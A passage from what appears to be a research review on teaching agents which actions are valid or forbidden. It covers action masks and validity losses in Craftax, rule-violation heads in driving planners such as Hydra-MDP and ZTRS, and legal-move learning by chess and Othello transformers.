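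| Mask and KL-balanced loss | Learned mask | 28.6 | 36.4 | 43.2 |

The agents that trained with only a mask fell to a score of −0.9 without it, probably because they died without achieving anything. Craftax extends an earlier game, Crafter, in which a player has at most nine health points and loses 0.1 of reward for each point lost, according to *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021). A player who loses all nine and earns no other reward therefore scores −0.9. The agents may have starved while repeating actions that did nothing, or walked into lava that the mask had always kept them out of.

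It is not entirely clear how the test worked. Zabounidis and colleagues describe it as removing the mask, but they list the scores with those for learned masks, which these agents had no trained heads to produce. If untrained heads filtered the actions, that filtering could have caused part of the collapse.

In MiniHack, the same agents' scores fell from between 0.9 and 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3. With either classification loss, agents there scored as well with a learned mask as with the true mask. In Craftax, masks learned with focal loss lowered the hybrid agent's score by more than half, while those learned with the KL-balanced loss lowered it by about 11%.

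### The learned mask against trial and error

The classification loss raised the score from −0.9 to 43.2, but the hybrid network trained without a mask scored 43.9, and a developer who has no true mask at run time could train that way instead. The recurrent network scored 36.4 with the learned mask and 36.7 without a mask. The simple network scored 28.6 and 26.9, though its scores varied a lot between runs. In Craftax-Classic, the learned mask was ahead by 0.1 and 0.6 points for two of the networks and behind by 0.8 for the third. An agent with a learned mask therefore does about as well as one that spent turns learning which actions were useless. Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the policy suffers because it trained with a perfect mask and then had to work with an imperfect one.

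The heads were right 99% of the time, but they make 43 predictions per step. If their errors were independent, about a third of steps would include at least one error. Calling every action invalid would have been right for 81–88% of predictions, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the heads predict rare but important actions such as descending.

One practical advantage of a learned mask is that a developer can compare the heads' predictions with the true rules and correct particular mistakes, which is hard to do with a policy that has learned the rules from experience. This might help with a robot that trains in simulation and then works in the real world, since the simulator can supply labels that aren't available in the real world. These benefits are a reason to use the mask as a filter, but they don't show that the policy behind it is any better.

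With the true mask on, the hybrid scored 48.8, compared with 45.6 for masking alone, a large gap relative to the variation between runs. Neither agent could take an invalid action in this test, so the loss must have helped the agent choose better among valid ones. This supports the idea that predicting validity gives the encoder features that the policy can use. However, the gain appeared with only one of the three networks. The recurrent agent scored 38.1 with the loss and 38.3 without it, and the simple agent scored 28.7 with it and 30.4 without it.

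The weight λ mattered surprisingly little. Zabounidis and colleagues used 10, far above the values that worked for Kartal and colleagues, but hybrid agents with weights from 0.1 to 20 reached training scores of about 43 to 46. The classification loss gets close to zero once the heads are accurate, so it probably has little influence on the encoder even when the weight is large. Reducing this loss also never requires the agent to give up reward, because an invalid action earns nothing.

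### The classification loss without a mask

Every run in the table that used a classification loss also used a mask during training, so these runs can't show whether the loss alone would lead a policy to choose fewer invalid actions. An appendix describes a closer test, in which a hybrid agent trained without a mask, using the KL-balanced loss at a weight of 20.

This agent learned more slowly than the masked agents at first, caught up by about 400 million steps and finished with a similar return. The comparison didn't include a plain unmasked agent, but an indirect comparison is possible. An agent trained with both the mask and the loss did about as well as this one when both used learned masks, which suggests a score of around 43 for this agent, close to the 43.9 of plain unmasked training. If so, adding the loss made little difference to an unmasked agent's final performance.

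It also didn't prevent suppression. The probability of descending on a ladder dropped below 0.001 within 100 million steps, then jumped back above 0.1 at around 125 to 150 million. The labels came from states that the agent had visited, and early on it had visited too few ladders for the heads to learn what was special about them. The same limit would apply to permission labels collected from an agent's own experience. They can't cover situations that the agent doesn't get into, so someone would have to add those situations to the training data on purpose.

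The appendix also has a little evidence that the classification loss can change the policy itself. Among masked agents, those trained with the loss gave a lower raw probability to descending where it was impossible. The mask blocks direct corrections to that score, and the loss doesn't train the policy head, so the change presumably came through the encoder. More distinct features for "on a ladder" and "not on a ladder" would let the policy head raise the score for descending on a ladder without raising it as much elsewhere.

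This concerns one action in the first fifth of training. A direct test would switch off both the true and learned masks for the agent trained with a mask and the KL-balanced loss, then count its invalid actions. Zabounidis and colleagues don't report that test, and their figure of 43.2 measures the policy and its filter together.

### Reading the feature correlations

Zabounidis and colleagues also calculated the Pearson correlation between the encoder's features from states where a given action was valid and those from states where it was invalid. A correlation of 1 means the two patterns of features match apart from their overall size and level, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

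In hybrid agents trained with only a mask, the correlation stayed between about 0.8 and 1. Adding the KL-balanced loss lowered it to about 0.4. They interpret this to mean that masking doesn't train the encoder to tell valid states from invalid ones, while the classification loss does. The gradient example makes this plausible, because the mask removes the updates that would have taught the encoder the difference.

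But a high correlation doesn't show that the information is missing. Suppose an encoder has 256 features with a standard deviation of 1, and only one of them changes, by three standard deviations, when the agent steps onto a ladder. The correlation between the two states would still be about 0.98, yet a linear head could use that one feature to detect whether the agent is on a ladder. The masked agents must have had some information about ladders, because they descended with a higher probability on them than elsewhere.

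A low correlation is also ambiguous. The features could differ because of the ladder's surroundings, or because the agent has just fought eight monsters, rather than because they encode whether the action is valid. Even if they do encode validity, the policy head may not use that information.

The figure is hard to interpret. The plain unmasked agent never saw a validity label, yet its correlation for descending fell to about 0.3, lower than that of the agents with the classification loss. Zabounidis and colleagues call this separation accidental, a side effect of the policy having suppressed the action. One could equally say that the agent learned where descending works from wasted turns, since the correlation would be the same in both cases.

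Freezing each encoder and training a new linear classifier to predict validity from its features would give better evidence. If the classifier did nearly as well on the masked agent's features as on the others, that agent's encoder would contain the information even though its policy did not need it. The 99% accuracy of the heads already shows that the encoders trained with them contain it. To test whether a policy uses the information, an experimenter could change the relevant features artificially and see whether the choice of action changes.

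### A policy that survived losing its mask

Huang and Ontañón also removed the mask from trained agents, but theirs kept much of their skill. The agents played a small real-time strategy game in which a worker collects resources, and all of them scored 40 with the mask on.

| Map size | Score after removing the mask | Commands per episode to a square with no valid unit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 33.5 | 64 |
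| 10 × 10 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 17.4 | 150 |

An episode lasted at most 200 steps, so on the larger maps the agents wasted most of their turns. On the largest map, they still found a valid unit roughly a quarter of the time, whereas picking a square at random would find one about once in 300 attempts.

One reason for the milder result is that the mask covered only part of each command, while in Craftax it covered everything. Each command had eight parts, and the mask covered two of them, the unit to command and the target of an attack. The agents had to learn the rest from experience, including whether to move or harvest and in which direction.

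The strategy game was also more forgiving, since a wasted turn only delays the harvest, while a Craftax player gets hungry and has monsters to deal with. It had one fixed layout for each map size, so the worker and the resources always started in the same places, and an agent could do quite well by remembering where the worker tends to be. Craftax generates a new world for each episode, so the agent has to recognise from the current state which actions will work. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap between the two results, and neither experiment varied them one at a time.

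### Earlier agents that learned what to exclude

*Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018) had earlier used a learned mask in *Zork*. Its agent used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. A second network, the action elimination network, predicted which commands the game would reject. Its labels came from the game's error messages, such as one saying there is no tree to climb. The agent dropped a command only if the prediction was still above a threshold after subtracting a margin for uncertainty, because wrongly removing a useful command could make the game impossible to finish.

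With 131 commands, the agent scored 39 points, compared with 13.5 for an earlier agent with about 150. With 1,227 commands, it scored 16. In a smaller quest with 215 commands, it did about as well as an agent given only 35 relevant ones. The network that learned about invalid commands was separate from the one that chose commands, so this learning could not improve the features used to choose. Zahavy and colleagues left shared features to future work, and Zabounidis and colleagues' heads are one way to share them. Zahavy and colleagues also suggested writing rules for some states and training the network to extend them to other states, which is close to what permission labels are for.

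Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, trained the agent to avoid rejected actions and used no filter at run time. In Q-learning, a rejected action is worth almost as much as the best action, because the agent stays where it is and can take the best action on the next turn. The rejected action's value is the best action's value times the discount, typically 0.99, and a 1% difference is hard to learn. They added a loss that pushes the value of a rejected action at least 0.1 below that of every valid action, and a separate classifier estimates which actions are valid.

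One test used a maze where the colour of the room determined which 3 of 15 actions worked. The ordinary agent reached the exit about 20% of the time and kept repeating rejected actions. The agent trained with the extra loss took fewer invalid actions and succeeded more often, both here and in a small text game. So a validity signal used only during training can reduce invalid actions, at least when it is applied to the numbers the agent uses to choose actions.

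Seurin and colleagues call the rejected actions forbidden, but the environment blocks them, so they are invalid actions. Their method assumes that the best policy would never take a rejected action, so the extra loss agrees with the reward. But for an action like the late cash refund, the two losses would conflict, and the result would depend on their weights.

### Tests in unfamiliar conditions

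Zabounidis and colleagues tested their agents in new worlds, but these came from the same generator as the training worlds. Their main results and appendices include no test outside that distribution, such as training on some floors of Craftax and testing on others. MiniHack has corridors with two, three and five rooms, so they could have trained an agent on the shorter ones and tested it on the longest. Without such a test, we don't know whether the heads would keep their 99% accuracy in worlds unlike those they were trained on.

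One study, *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC* by Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues, does compare masked and unmasked training in conditions that the agents hadn't met. The agents were trained to assign computing tasks from passing vehicles to roadside servers. An assignment is invalid if the server lacks the capacity, or if it keeps a vehicle on its current server when the vehicle needs to move to a new one. One agent had a mask, and the other received a penalty for each invalid choice. The masked agent learned faster and earned more reward, about 280 against 240 to 250. The penalized agent's invalid choices fell from a peak of nearly 65% to about 3%.

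Sayegh and colleagues then raised the number of servers or vehicles beyond the training range. The masked agent's share of accepted requests dropped steeply, while the unmasked agent's declined more gradually and ended up higher. They also estimated how much each input contributed to the agents' decisions. Inputs that determine validity, such as a server's free capacity, accounted for 60% of the total in the unmasked agent and 52% in the masked one. The difference is modest and depends on how they grouped the inputs.

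It is unclear from the study whether the mask stayed on during the tests with more servers and vehicles. If it did, the masked agent was choosing poorly among valid servers, but if it didn't, the agent may have started choosing invalid ones, as the Craftax agents seem to have done. Neither agent had a validity loss, so the study doesn't show whether adding one to the masked agent would have made it perform better in these tests.

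## Driving: planners trained to predict rule violations

A car can drive on the pavement or through a red light, and may reach its destination sooner by doing so. These actions are forbidden, whereas trying a locked door or a useless command in the games has no effect. Several research groups have trained driving planners on labels that mark rule violations. A planner takes in camera images or a map of the surroundings and outputs a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds.

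### What good drivers don't demonstrate

Good drivers almost never crash or leave the road, so recordings of them contain hardly any examples of either. Suppose a driver passes a parked van with half a metre to spare. A path one metre further from the van would be harmless, but one a metre closer would hit it. An imitation loss that measures distance from the recorded path penalises both equally, much as the shop's recordings did not distinguish a forbidden refund from a permitted refusal.

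Small errors also accumulate. Once the car has drifted half a metre from where a human would be, its situation differs slightly from those in the recordings, which makes further errors more likely.

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes these problems in a planner built at the driverless-car company Waymo. The planner was trained on about 26 million examples from 60 days of continuous driving. It also received a top-down drawing of the road, so it didn't have to recognise anything in camera images. When trained only to imitate, it still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

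To supply the missing examples, they shifted the middle of some recorded paths by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original endpoint. Some of the altered paths hit other cars or left the road. They also added a collision loss:

L_collision = (1/WH) · Σ_{x,y} B(x,y) · Obj(x,y)

Here B(x,y) is the planner's probability that its own car will cover a given pixel of the drawing, Obj(x,y) is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise, and W and H are the drawing's dimensions. A similar loss penalises overlap with anything that isn't road. Unlike L_permission, these losses act directly on the planned path. They are useful only with the altered examples, because a planner that closely imitates safe driving rarely plans a path that overlaps another road user or leaves the road.

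Bansal and colleagues added these ingredients one at a time and ran each planner through 20 simulated variations of each situation.

| Training | Passing a parked car | Recovering from a bad starting position |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Hits it about half the time, sometimes gets stuck | Never recovers |
| Altered paths added | Hits it about half the time | Recovers half the time |
| Extra losses added | Hits it about half the time | Recovers half the time |
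| Imitation loss halved | Hits it about half the time | Always recovers |
| Imitation loss dropped for a random half of examples | Hits it 10% of the time | Always recovers |

The extra losses made little difference until the researchers weakened the imitation loss, probably because some altered paths include collisions, so the imitation loss trained the planner to copy behaviour that the collision loss penalised. The last planner wasn't better in every situation. Behind a slow car, it twice tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. With 20 trials per situation, small differences could be due to chance.

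The pure imitator predicted the human drivers' paths more accurately than the last planner did, but drove far worse. How closely a planner matches human demonstrations is therefore a poor measure of whether it follows rules.

### Choosing from thousands of paths

In *Hydra-MDP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned planning into a choice from a fixed list of 8,192 typical trajectories, which they made by grouping 700,000 four-second trajectories from recorded driving. For every training scene, a simulator ran each candidate and scored it against a set of rules. The simulator had access to the true positions of the road edges and other vehicles, while the planner had only cameras and a laser scanner.

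The rules came from a benchmark that *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced. Its simulator carries out the planned path while other road users repeat their recorded movements, without reacting to the car. It combines the results into one score:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collisions, so some collisions don't count, such as those that happen while the planner's car is standing still. DAC is 1 if the car stays in the drivable area and 0 if it doesn't. EP measures progress as a share of an estimated safe maximum, TTC checks that the car is never about to hit something, and C measures comfort. Because the rest of the score is multiplied by NC and DAC, a path that leaves the drivable area scores zero however fast and smooth it is. Researchers report averages over many scenes, multiplied by 100.

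Hydra-MDP has one head that imitates human drivers, giving candidates near the recorded path a higher probability. Each of the other heads predicts the simulator's verdict on one rule, using the same binary cross-entropy as L_permission. All the heads share an encoder. At run time the planner picks the candidate with the highest value of

w₁ log S_im + w₂ log S_NC + w₃ log S_DAC + w₄ log(5·S_TTC + 2·S_C + 5·S_EP)

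where each S is a head's output. This is a soft version of the learned masks in Craftax, because a low predicted chance of passing a rule makes the logarithm strongly negative. The best weights were between 0.01 and 0.1 for imitation and between 0.1 and 1 for the collision and drivable-area heads. Suppose w₁ is 0.05 and w₂ is 1. A candidate that the imitation head rates 100 times as likely as another gains only 0.23. If its predicted chance of avoiding a collision is 0.01 instead of 0.99, it loses 4.6.

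### Results on ordinary scenes

The comparison below uses Navtest, NAVSIM's standard set of real scenes. The imitation-only planner is a version of VADv2, an earlier system, with the same perception network and number of candidates. Every planner scored 100 on comfort.

| Planner | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 97.2 | 89.1 | 76.0 | 91.6 | 80.9 |
| One extra head for the overall score | 97.5 | 88.9 | 74.8 | 92.5 | 80.2 |
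| A head for each rule | 97.9 | 91.7 | 77.6 | 92.9 | 83.0 |
| The same, with tuned weights | 98.1 | 96.1 | 77.8 | 93.9 | 85.7 |
| The same, with a head for progress | 98.3 | 96.0 | 78.7 | 94.6 | 86.5 |

The share of scenes in which the car left the drivable area fell from 10.9% to 4.0%. Progress went up slightly, so the planner wasn't avoiding violations simply by driving slowly. Collisions were already rare and fell less. Predicting the overall score with one head was no better than imitation, which suggests that the planner learns more from a separate label for each rule.

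*Hydra-MDP++* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) added rules for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. An ordinary imitation planner already obeyed traffic lights in 99.9% of scenes, because good drivers routinely demonstrate stopping at red lights. The traffic-light rule therefore had almost no room to improve the planner. With the smaller of two image networks, the new rules raised the driving-direction score from 97.5 to 98.9 and the lane-keeping score from 65.5 to 67.2, while the progress score fell from 80.4 to 79.2.

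### Better features or a better filter

The rule heads might improve the encoder, or they might just filter out bad candidates at run time. In the Hydra-MDP table, off-road driving fell by 7 points between imitation only and tuned rule heads. Adding the heads, which changed both the encoder and the run-time choice, accounted for 2.6 points. Tuning the weights, which changed only the run-time choice, accounted for the other 4.4, cutting off-road driving from 8.3% of scenes to 3.9%. Hydra-MDP++ showed almost the same effect from tuning, a drop from 8% to 4%.

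Researchers could separate those two effects by training all the heads, then setting w₂, w₃ and w₄ to zero so that the imitation head chooses alone. Neither Hydra paper reports this test. Hydra-MDP++ does report that adding perception tasks whose outputs weren't used to choose a path lowered the score from 86.6 to 86.1. Those tasks didn't use rule labels, but the result is a reason to doubt that every relevant extra task will improve the features.

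A later system, GTRS, improved driving scores by filtering a planner's paths without changing the planner. In *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained one network to generate 100 paths by imitation and a separate network to score them. On Navhard, a harder set of scenes, picking one of the generated paths at random scored 25.6, while using the scorer to pick scored 36.7.

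DriveSTA, a planner from November 2026, offers some evidence that rule labels can also improve the paths a planner proposes. To train it, Rao, Tang and colleagues (*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, 2026) bent each recorded path in many directions, simulated the results, and kept up to 32 varied, high-scoring alternatives per scene. They then trained the planner's 64 proposals to cover these alternatives as well as the human path. With the scorer's training unchanged, the best proposal in each scene scored 99.8 on average, up from 99.3, and the chosen proposal scored 94.4, up from 93.8.

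Choosing among the proposals still mattered far more. In a sample of 128 scenes, the average proposal scored about 75, and a second stage that adjusted the proposals raised this to 81. The paths that DriveSTA selects average about 95 on Navtest. The proposals are meant to be varied, so their average probably understates how well a planner trained to produce a single path would do. But the comparison still shows that the low violation rate depends heavily on the scorer.

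### Scenes unlike the training data

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduces Navhard, a benchmark for testing planners that have drifted off course. It starts with 450 difficult real scenes. The team reconstructed the surroundings of each scene in 3D, then rendered what the cameras would show four seconds later from other positions, up to 2 metres to either side of the human driver's path and at various distances along it. This gave 5,462 synthetic scenes. The benchmark multiplies a planner's score on the real scene by its score on the matching synthetic scenes, giving more weight to the synthetic scenes near where the planner's own plan would have taken it. The benchmark's extended score, EPDMS, also covers traffic lights, driving direction, lane keeping and consistency between successive plans.

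Cao and colleagues checked whether poor rendering made these scenes hard. An imitation planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered copies from the same positions, but 44.2 from the new positions, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar positions.

The planner ZTRS did without human demonstrations. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, trained its policy head on the simulator's score for every one of 16,384 candidates, using the gradient

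g = Σ_a Ψ(s,a) · ∇π(a|s)

where Ψ is the score, with a deduction for plans that clash with the previous one. The scores therefore train the policy head directly. ZTRS still uses separate rule heads at run time, so its results combine a trained policy with a filter.

The table compares it with LTF, an imitation planner with the same type of image network. Each pair of numbers gives the result on real scenes, then on synthetic ones.

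| Navhard result | LTF (imitation) | ZTRS (rule scores) |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collisions | 97.3 / 79.4 | 98.4 / 91.8 |
| Drivable area | 80.2 / 69.0 | 92.9 / 88.3 |
| Progress | 83.4 / 83.8 | 62.8 / 54.6 |
| EPDMS | 23.1 | 39.9 |

The rate of leaving the drivable area fell from about 20% to 7% in real scenes and from 31% to 12% in synthetic ones, a little over 60% in both. The advantage therefore held up in unfamiliar positions, although both planners broke the rule more often there. But ZTRS made much less progress, which gave it fewer chances to leave the road. The planners also differ in other ways, including the fixed list of candidates, so the labels may not account for the whole reduction.

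The reward has a large effect on how cautiously ZTRS drives. When the researchers rewarded only safety, the planner scored 63.3 for progress on Navtest and 98.6 for collisions, where higher is safer. Adding a reward for progress raised the progress score to 83.8 and lowered the collision score only to 98.4. The planner rewarded only for safety showed a mild form of avoidance, because it gave up a lot of permitted driving for almost no extra safety.

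ZTRS also did well in HUGSIM, a simulator in which each action changes what the cameras show next. At all four levels of difficulty, it beat a GTRS planner that had learned from both humans and rules, for example by 21.1 to 16.2 on hard scenarios. This makes it less likely that ZTRS had merely learned to exploit the benchmark's four-second simulations.

The filter gets less reliable in unfamiliar scenes. With the largest image network, halving the list of candidate paths at run time lowered ZTRS's score on real scenes from 76.1 to 73.4 but raised it on synthetic ones from 50.5 to 59.9. The researchers attribute the gain to reduced complexity. The shorter list may have helped because it gives the heads fewer chances to overrate a bad path, and the planner picks whichever path they rate highest.

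### How the planners rank in late 2026

Rao and colleagues compared DriveSTA with other recent planners in November 2026. The leading ones all trained on extra simulated scenes.

| Planner | Navtest (PDMS) | Navhard (EPDMS) | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSTA-Scale | 95.6 | 56.1 | 46.7 |
| DriveZero-Scale | 95.3 | 57.1 | 46.6 |
| FPD-Drive | 94.9 | 55.9 | 45.1 |
| DrivoR-Scale | 94.6 | 54.6 | 38.1 |

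DriveSTA-Scale's Navhard score comes from a version without the second stage. DriveZero first uses reinforcement learning with full knowledge of the scene, then trains a camera-based planner to copy the result. FPD-Drive learns from a teacher with access to recordings of what happens next, and uses a simulator to filter the teacher's suggestions.

The top three are effectively tied. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that Navhard scores vary by about 1 point between training runs and by up to 2 points within a run. Rao and colleagues also trained each version of DriveSTA only once and reported its best result on the test set, which tends to overstate a planner's performance.

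Comparisons with scores from 2025 are even harder, because the benchmark's organisers corrected an error in the scoring. *DriveFuture* (2026) lists scores from before and after the correction separately. ZTRS's score on the official leaderboard rose from 45.5 to 48.1, although its results on the individual rules were almost identical. Rao and colleagues' table still gives a 2025 figure for ZTRS.

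These problems are too small to explain the gap between the leading planners and those trained by imitation alone. On the March 2026 leaderboard, LTF scored 25.1. PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner that receives the true positions of everything around it, scored 56.6, about the same as the best current camera-based planners.

### When the simulator's rules are wrong

Training on a rule-based score does not reward a planner for following rules that the score leaves out. The original NAVSIM score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction, as *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) points out, so a planner could score well while straying into oncoming lanes.

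A planner can get worse at following a rule that its training labels omit, even as its benchmark score improves. DriveSTA's labels judged each plan separately and didn't cover consistency between successive plans. Extra training data raised its Navhard score from 50.8 to 56.1, but its consistency score on the synthetic scenes fell from 70.6 to 32.3. When ZTRS's developers added a penalty for inconsistent plans, its equivalent score on Navtest rose from 53.8 to 77.2.

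Rules can also forbid sensible driving. The simulator counts entering the opposite lane as a violation, even when a car needs to do so briefly to get past an obstacle. To allow for this, Cao and colleagues made the extended score ignore any violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene. They acknowledge that this can hide real mistakes, since humans don't always drive safely. ZTRS was trained without this exception, so some of its labels marked justified manoeuvres as wrong. Checkers for language-model agents can also reject legitimate actions.

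In 55% of the scenes for which Rao and colleagues found suitable alternatives to the human driver's path, at least one alternative scored higher. Human drivers who scored below 95 almost always lost points only for progress. Some of those drivers may have been needlessly slow, but others may have slowed down for reasons the simulator doesn't model.

*DriveJudge* (2026) tested how well the extended score matches human judgement by using it to pick the path that people preferred. The score was right 56.5% of the time, while choosing the path closer to the recorded human one was right 70.5% of the time. A vision-language model that could also use the rules reached 82.8%. *DriveCritic* (2025) likewise criticises the score for ignoring context. These weaknesses are a good reason to keep some imitation in training, even though a planner trained only by imitation is far more likely to drive off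 the road.

Developers can correct some of these problems without retraining, because the rule heads remain separate at run time. *Driving on Registers* (2026), which introduced DrivoR, shows that changing the weights on the predicted scores produces much shorter and less aggressive paths, which are better suited to Navhard's unfamiliar scenes. But changing the weights can't account for a rule that no head has learned to predict.

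## Chess and Othello: learning the rules from moves alone

Imitation works much better in board games than in driving, where planners that only imitated people left the drivable area in about a tenth of ordinary scenes. A network trained on enough recorded games, without being told the rules, will choose a legal move almost every time, even on boards unlike any in its training data.

### A chess model trained on best moves

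In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to choose chess moves. The chess engine Stockfish had scored every legal move in about 528 million positions from games on the website Lichess, and the network learned to reproduce the highest-scoring move in each position. Its input was the full position, written as a line of text, and its output was a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves. The training never marked the other moves as legal or illegal, and no filter blocked illegal choices. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a random choice among the 1,968 would be legal less than 2% of the time.

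Before training, the researchers removed the 0.43% of positions in which a player had more pieces of some type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can happen only after a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. They tested on such positions, as well as on shuffled starting positions and artificial boards with up to 15 white knights and four rooks.

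| Test positions | Legal move | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with removed piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Games with extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Games with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
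| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

On the knights-and-rooks boards, the network rarely chose Stockfish's move, but nine in ten of its moves were legal. So it had learned something about how pieces move that didn't depend on recognizing good moves.

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play full games. Its moves were legal 99.92% of the time in ordinary chess, 99.36% in Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, and 95.96% in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king. The Chess960 rate is higher than the network's rate on the starting positions alone, probably because Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side before the network took over. If errors were independent, a player with these per-move rates who made 40 moves per game would break a rule in about 3% of ordinary games, 23% of Chess960 games and 81% of Horde games.

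In chess, unlike in the shop's recordings, nearly every kind of legal move is the best one in some position. A bishop move that loses on one board can win on another, but a bishop never moves straight up the board in any of the 525 million positions. The network can learn to tell bad moves from illegal ones by comparing positions. The test boards were new, but the training games contained many examples of the rules that applied to them.

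### Pinned pieces and checks

All four illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles involved a pinned piece, which can't move because doing so would expose its own king to attack. Of the 1,000 puzzles, 342 had a pinned piece on the board, so the network failed in 1.2% of those and in none of the rest. That rate may understate the network's tendency to make this error, since it often had no reason to move the pinned piece. In one of the failures, the illegal queen move would have been checkmate if it had been legal, which makes it one of the few errors in these experiments that resembles a tempting but forbidden action.

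Chess rules that depend on what the opponent could do next, such as the ban on exposing one's own king by moving a pinned piece, seem to take longer to learn than rules about how a single piece moves, such as that a rook can't move diagonally. Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, trained smaller transformers on games written only as lists of moves, so the networks had to keep track of the board themselves. In each of 1,000 tests, the network was given part of an unseen game and the square of the piece to move, and had to output the square to move it to.

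| Error, out of 1,000 tests | 15,000 training games | 200,000 training games |
|---|---|---|
| The piece can't move that way | 168 | 1 |
| Another piece is in the way | 48 | 10 |
| The player's king is left in check | 40 | 12 |

A harder version of the test specified a movable piece other than the one the player had moved. Errors that left the king in check fell only from 80 to 49 in this version. The network did worst when the king was already in check and another piece had to end the check. Even with 200,000 training games, it chose an illegal square in 16 of 33 such tests.

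A network can also miss a rule completely if the demonstrations never cover it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) left replies to check in the games their chess models read, but excluded those moves from the loss. When in check, the largest of these models tested in detail put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check, compared with 2% for a model with ordinary training. Yet it could still pick out good moves among the legal replies. The legal reply it rated most likely was the move played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the other model and 30% expected by chance.

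Learning one part of the rule did little to help a model learn the rest. Marosi and Antal took a small model that had seen only games without a check and trained it on 3,072 replies to checks by knights, which a player can't block by putting a piece in between. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in new knight checks. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, it fell from 39% to 35%, but training on examples of blocking raised it to 89%. The success of Mészáros and colleagues therefore shows that a network can apply a demonstrated rule to strange boards, which is much easier than working out all or part of a rule that nobody demonstrated.

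### Choosing one legal move and knowing them all

A player needs only one legal move per turn, so a network can appear flawless even if it predicts the other legal moves poorly. Toshniwal measured both whether the network's top choice was legal and how well it predicted the full set of legal moves. For the second measure, if the named piece could legally move to R squares, the test took the network's R most probable squares and calculated the percentage that were legal. If a bishop had five legal squares and four of the network's top five were legal, the score would be 80%.

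With 200,000 training games, the network's top prediction was legal in 97.7% of tests, but it scored 85.6% on this wider measure. When the test named a piece other than the one the player moved, these figures fell to 91.9% and 83.8%. These scores cover the squares one piece could legally move to, about five on average, so they don't show how well the network predicts all the legal moves on the board.

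Toshniwal attributes the gap to training on real games, in which players favour sensible moves over merely legal ones. Good players avoid both legal blunders and illegal moves, so training on their games does little to make the network rank one above the other.

Mészáros and colleagues report that their network first learned to find one legal move and later learned to identify them all. Their evidence is that the total probability on legal moves rose towards 1. But that total would also be 1 if the network put all its probability on one legal move, so it doesn't show that the network could identify the others. Fine-tuning a language model on explicit questions about which moves are legal tests this more directly.

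### Random and championship games in Othello

Demonstrations can cover every allowed move if the players choose at random. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games. Both models received only lists of moves.

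If a position has k legal moves and the player picks each with equal probability, the average imitation loss is

−(1/k) · Σ_{a legal} log π(a|s)

As with KG-A2C's validity labels, the loss is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves. Here, though, the network has to learn this from many single sampled moves, so random games are a slow way to supply permission labels. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network does learn this even spread.

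The network trained on random games made illegal moves 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the one trained on championship games and 93% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a network only on games that didn't begin with it. That network still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so it hadn't just memorised games.

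They also trained classifiers, known as probes, to read the contents of each square from the networks' features. The best probes misread 1.7% of squares for the random-game network and 9.4% for the championship one, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. Altering the features so that a probe read a disc as the other colour changed the predicted moves to match the altered board, so the network was using this information to choose its moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes on Othello-GPT can also separate legal moves from illegal ones and tell whether a move is illegal because the square is occupied, the disc traps nothing or it is the other player's turn.

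### Detours

The two Othello networks differ far more when random moves lead to positions they would not usually reach. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, had each network play whole games but occasionally replaced its move with a random legal one. The table shows how many games contained no illegal move.

| Moves replaced | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
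|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% |
| 25% | 1% | 97% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |

The championship network played only legal moves when no moves were replaced. A game lasts about 60 moves, so at a replacement rate of 1%, only about 45% of games contain a replacement. Since 34% of games included an illegal move, a single unexpected move was probably enough to cause one about three times in four.

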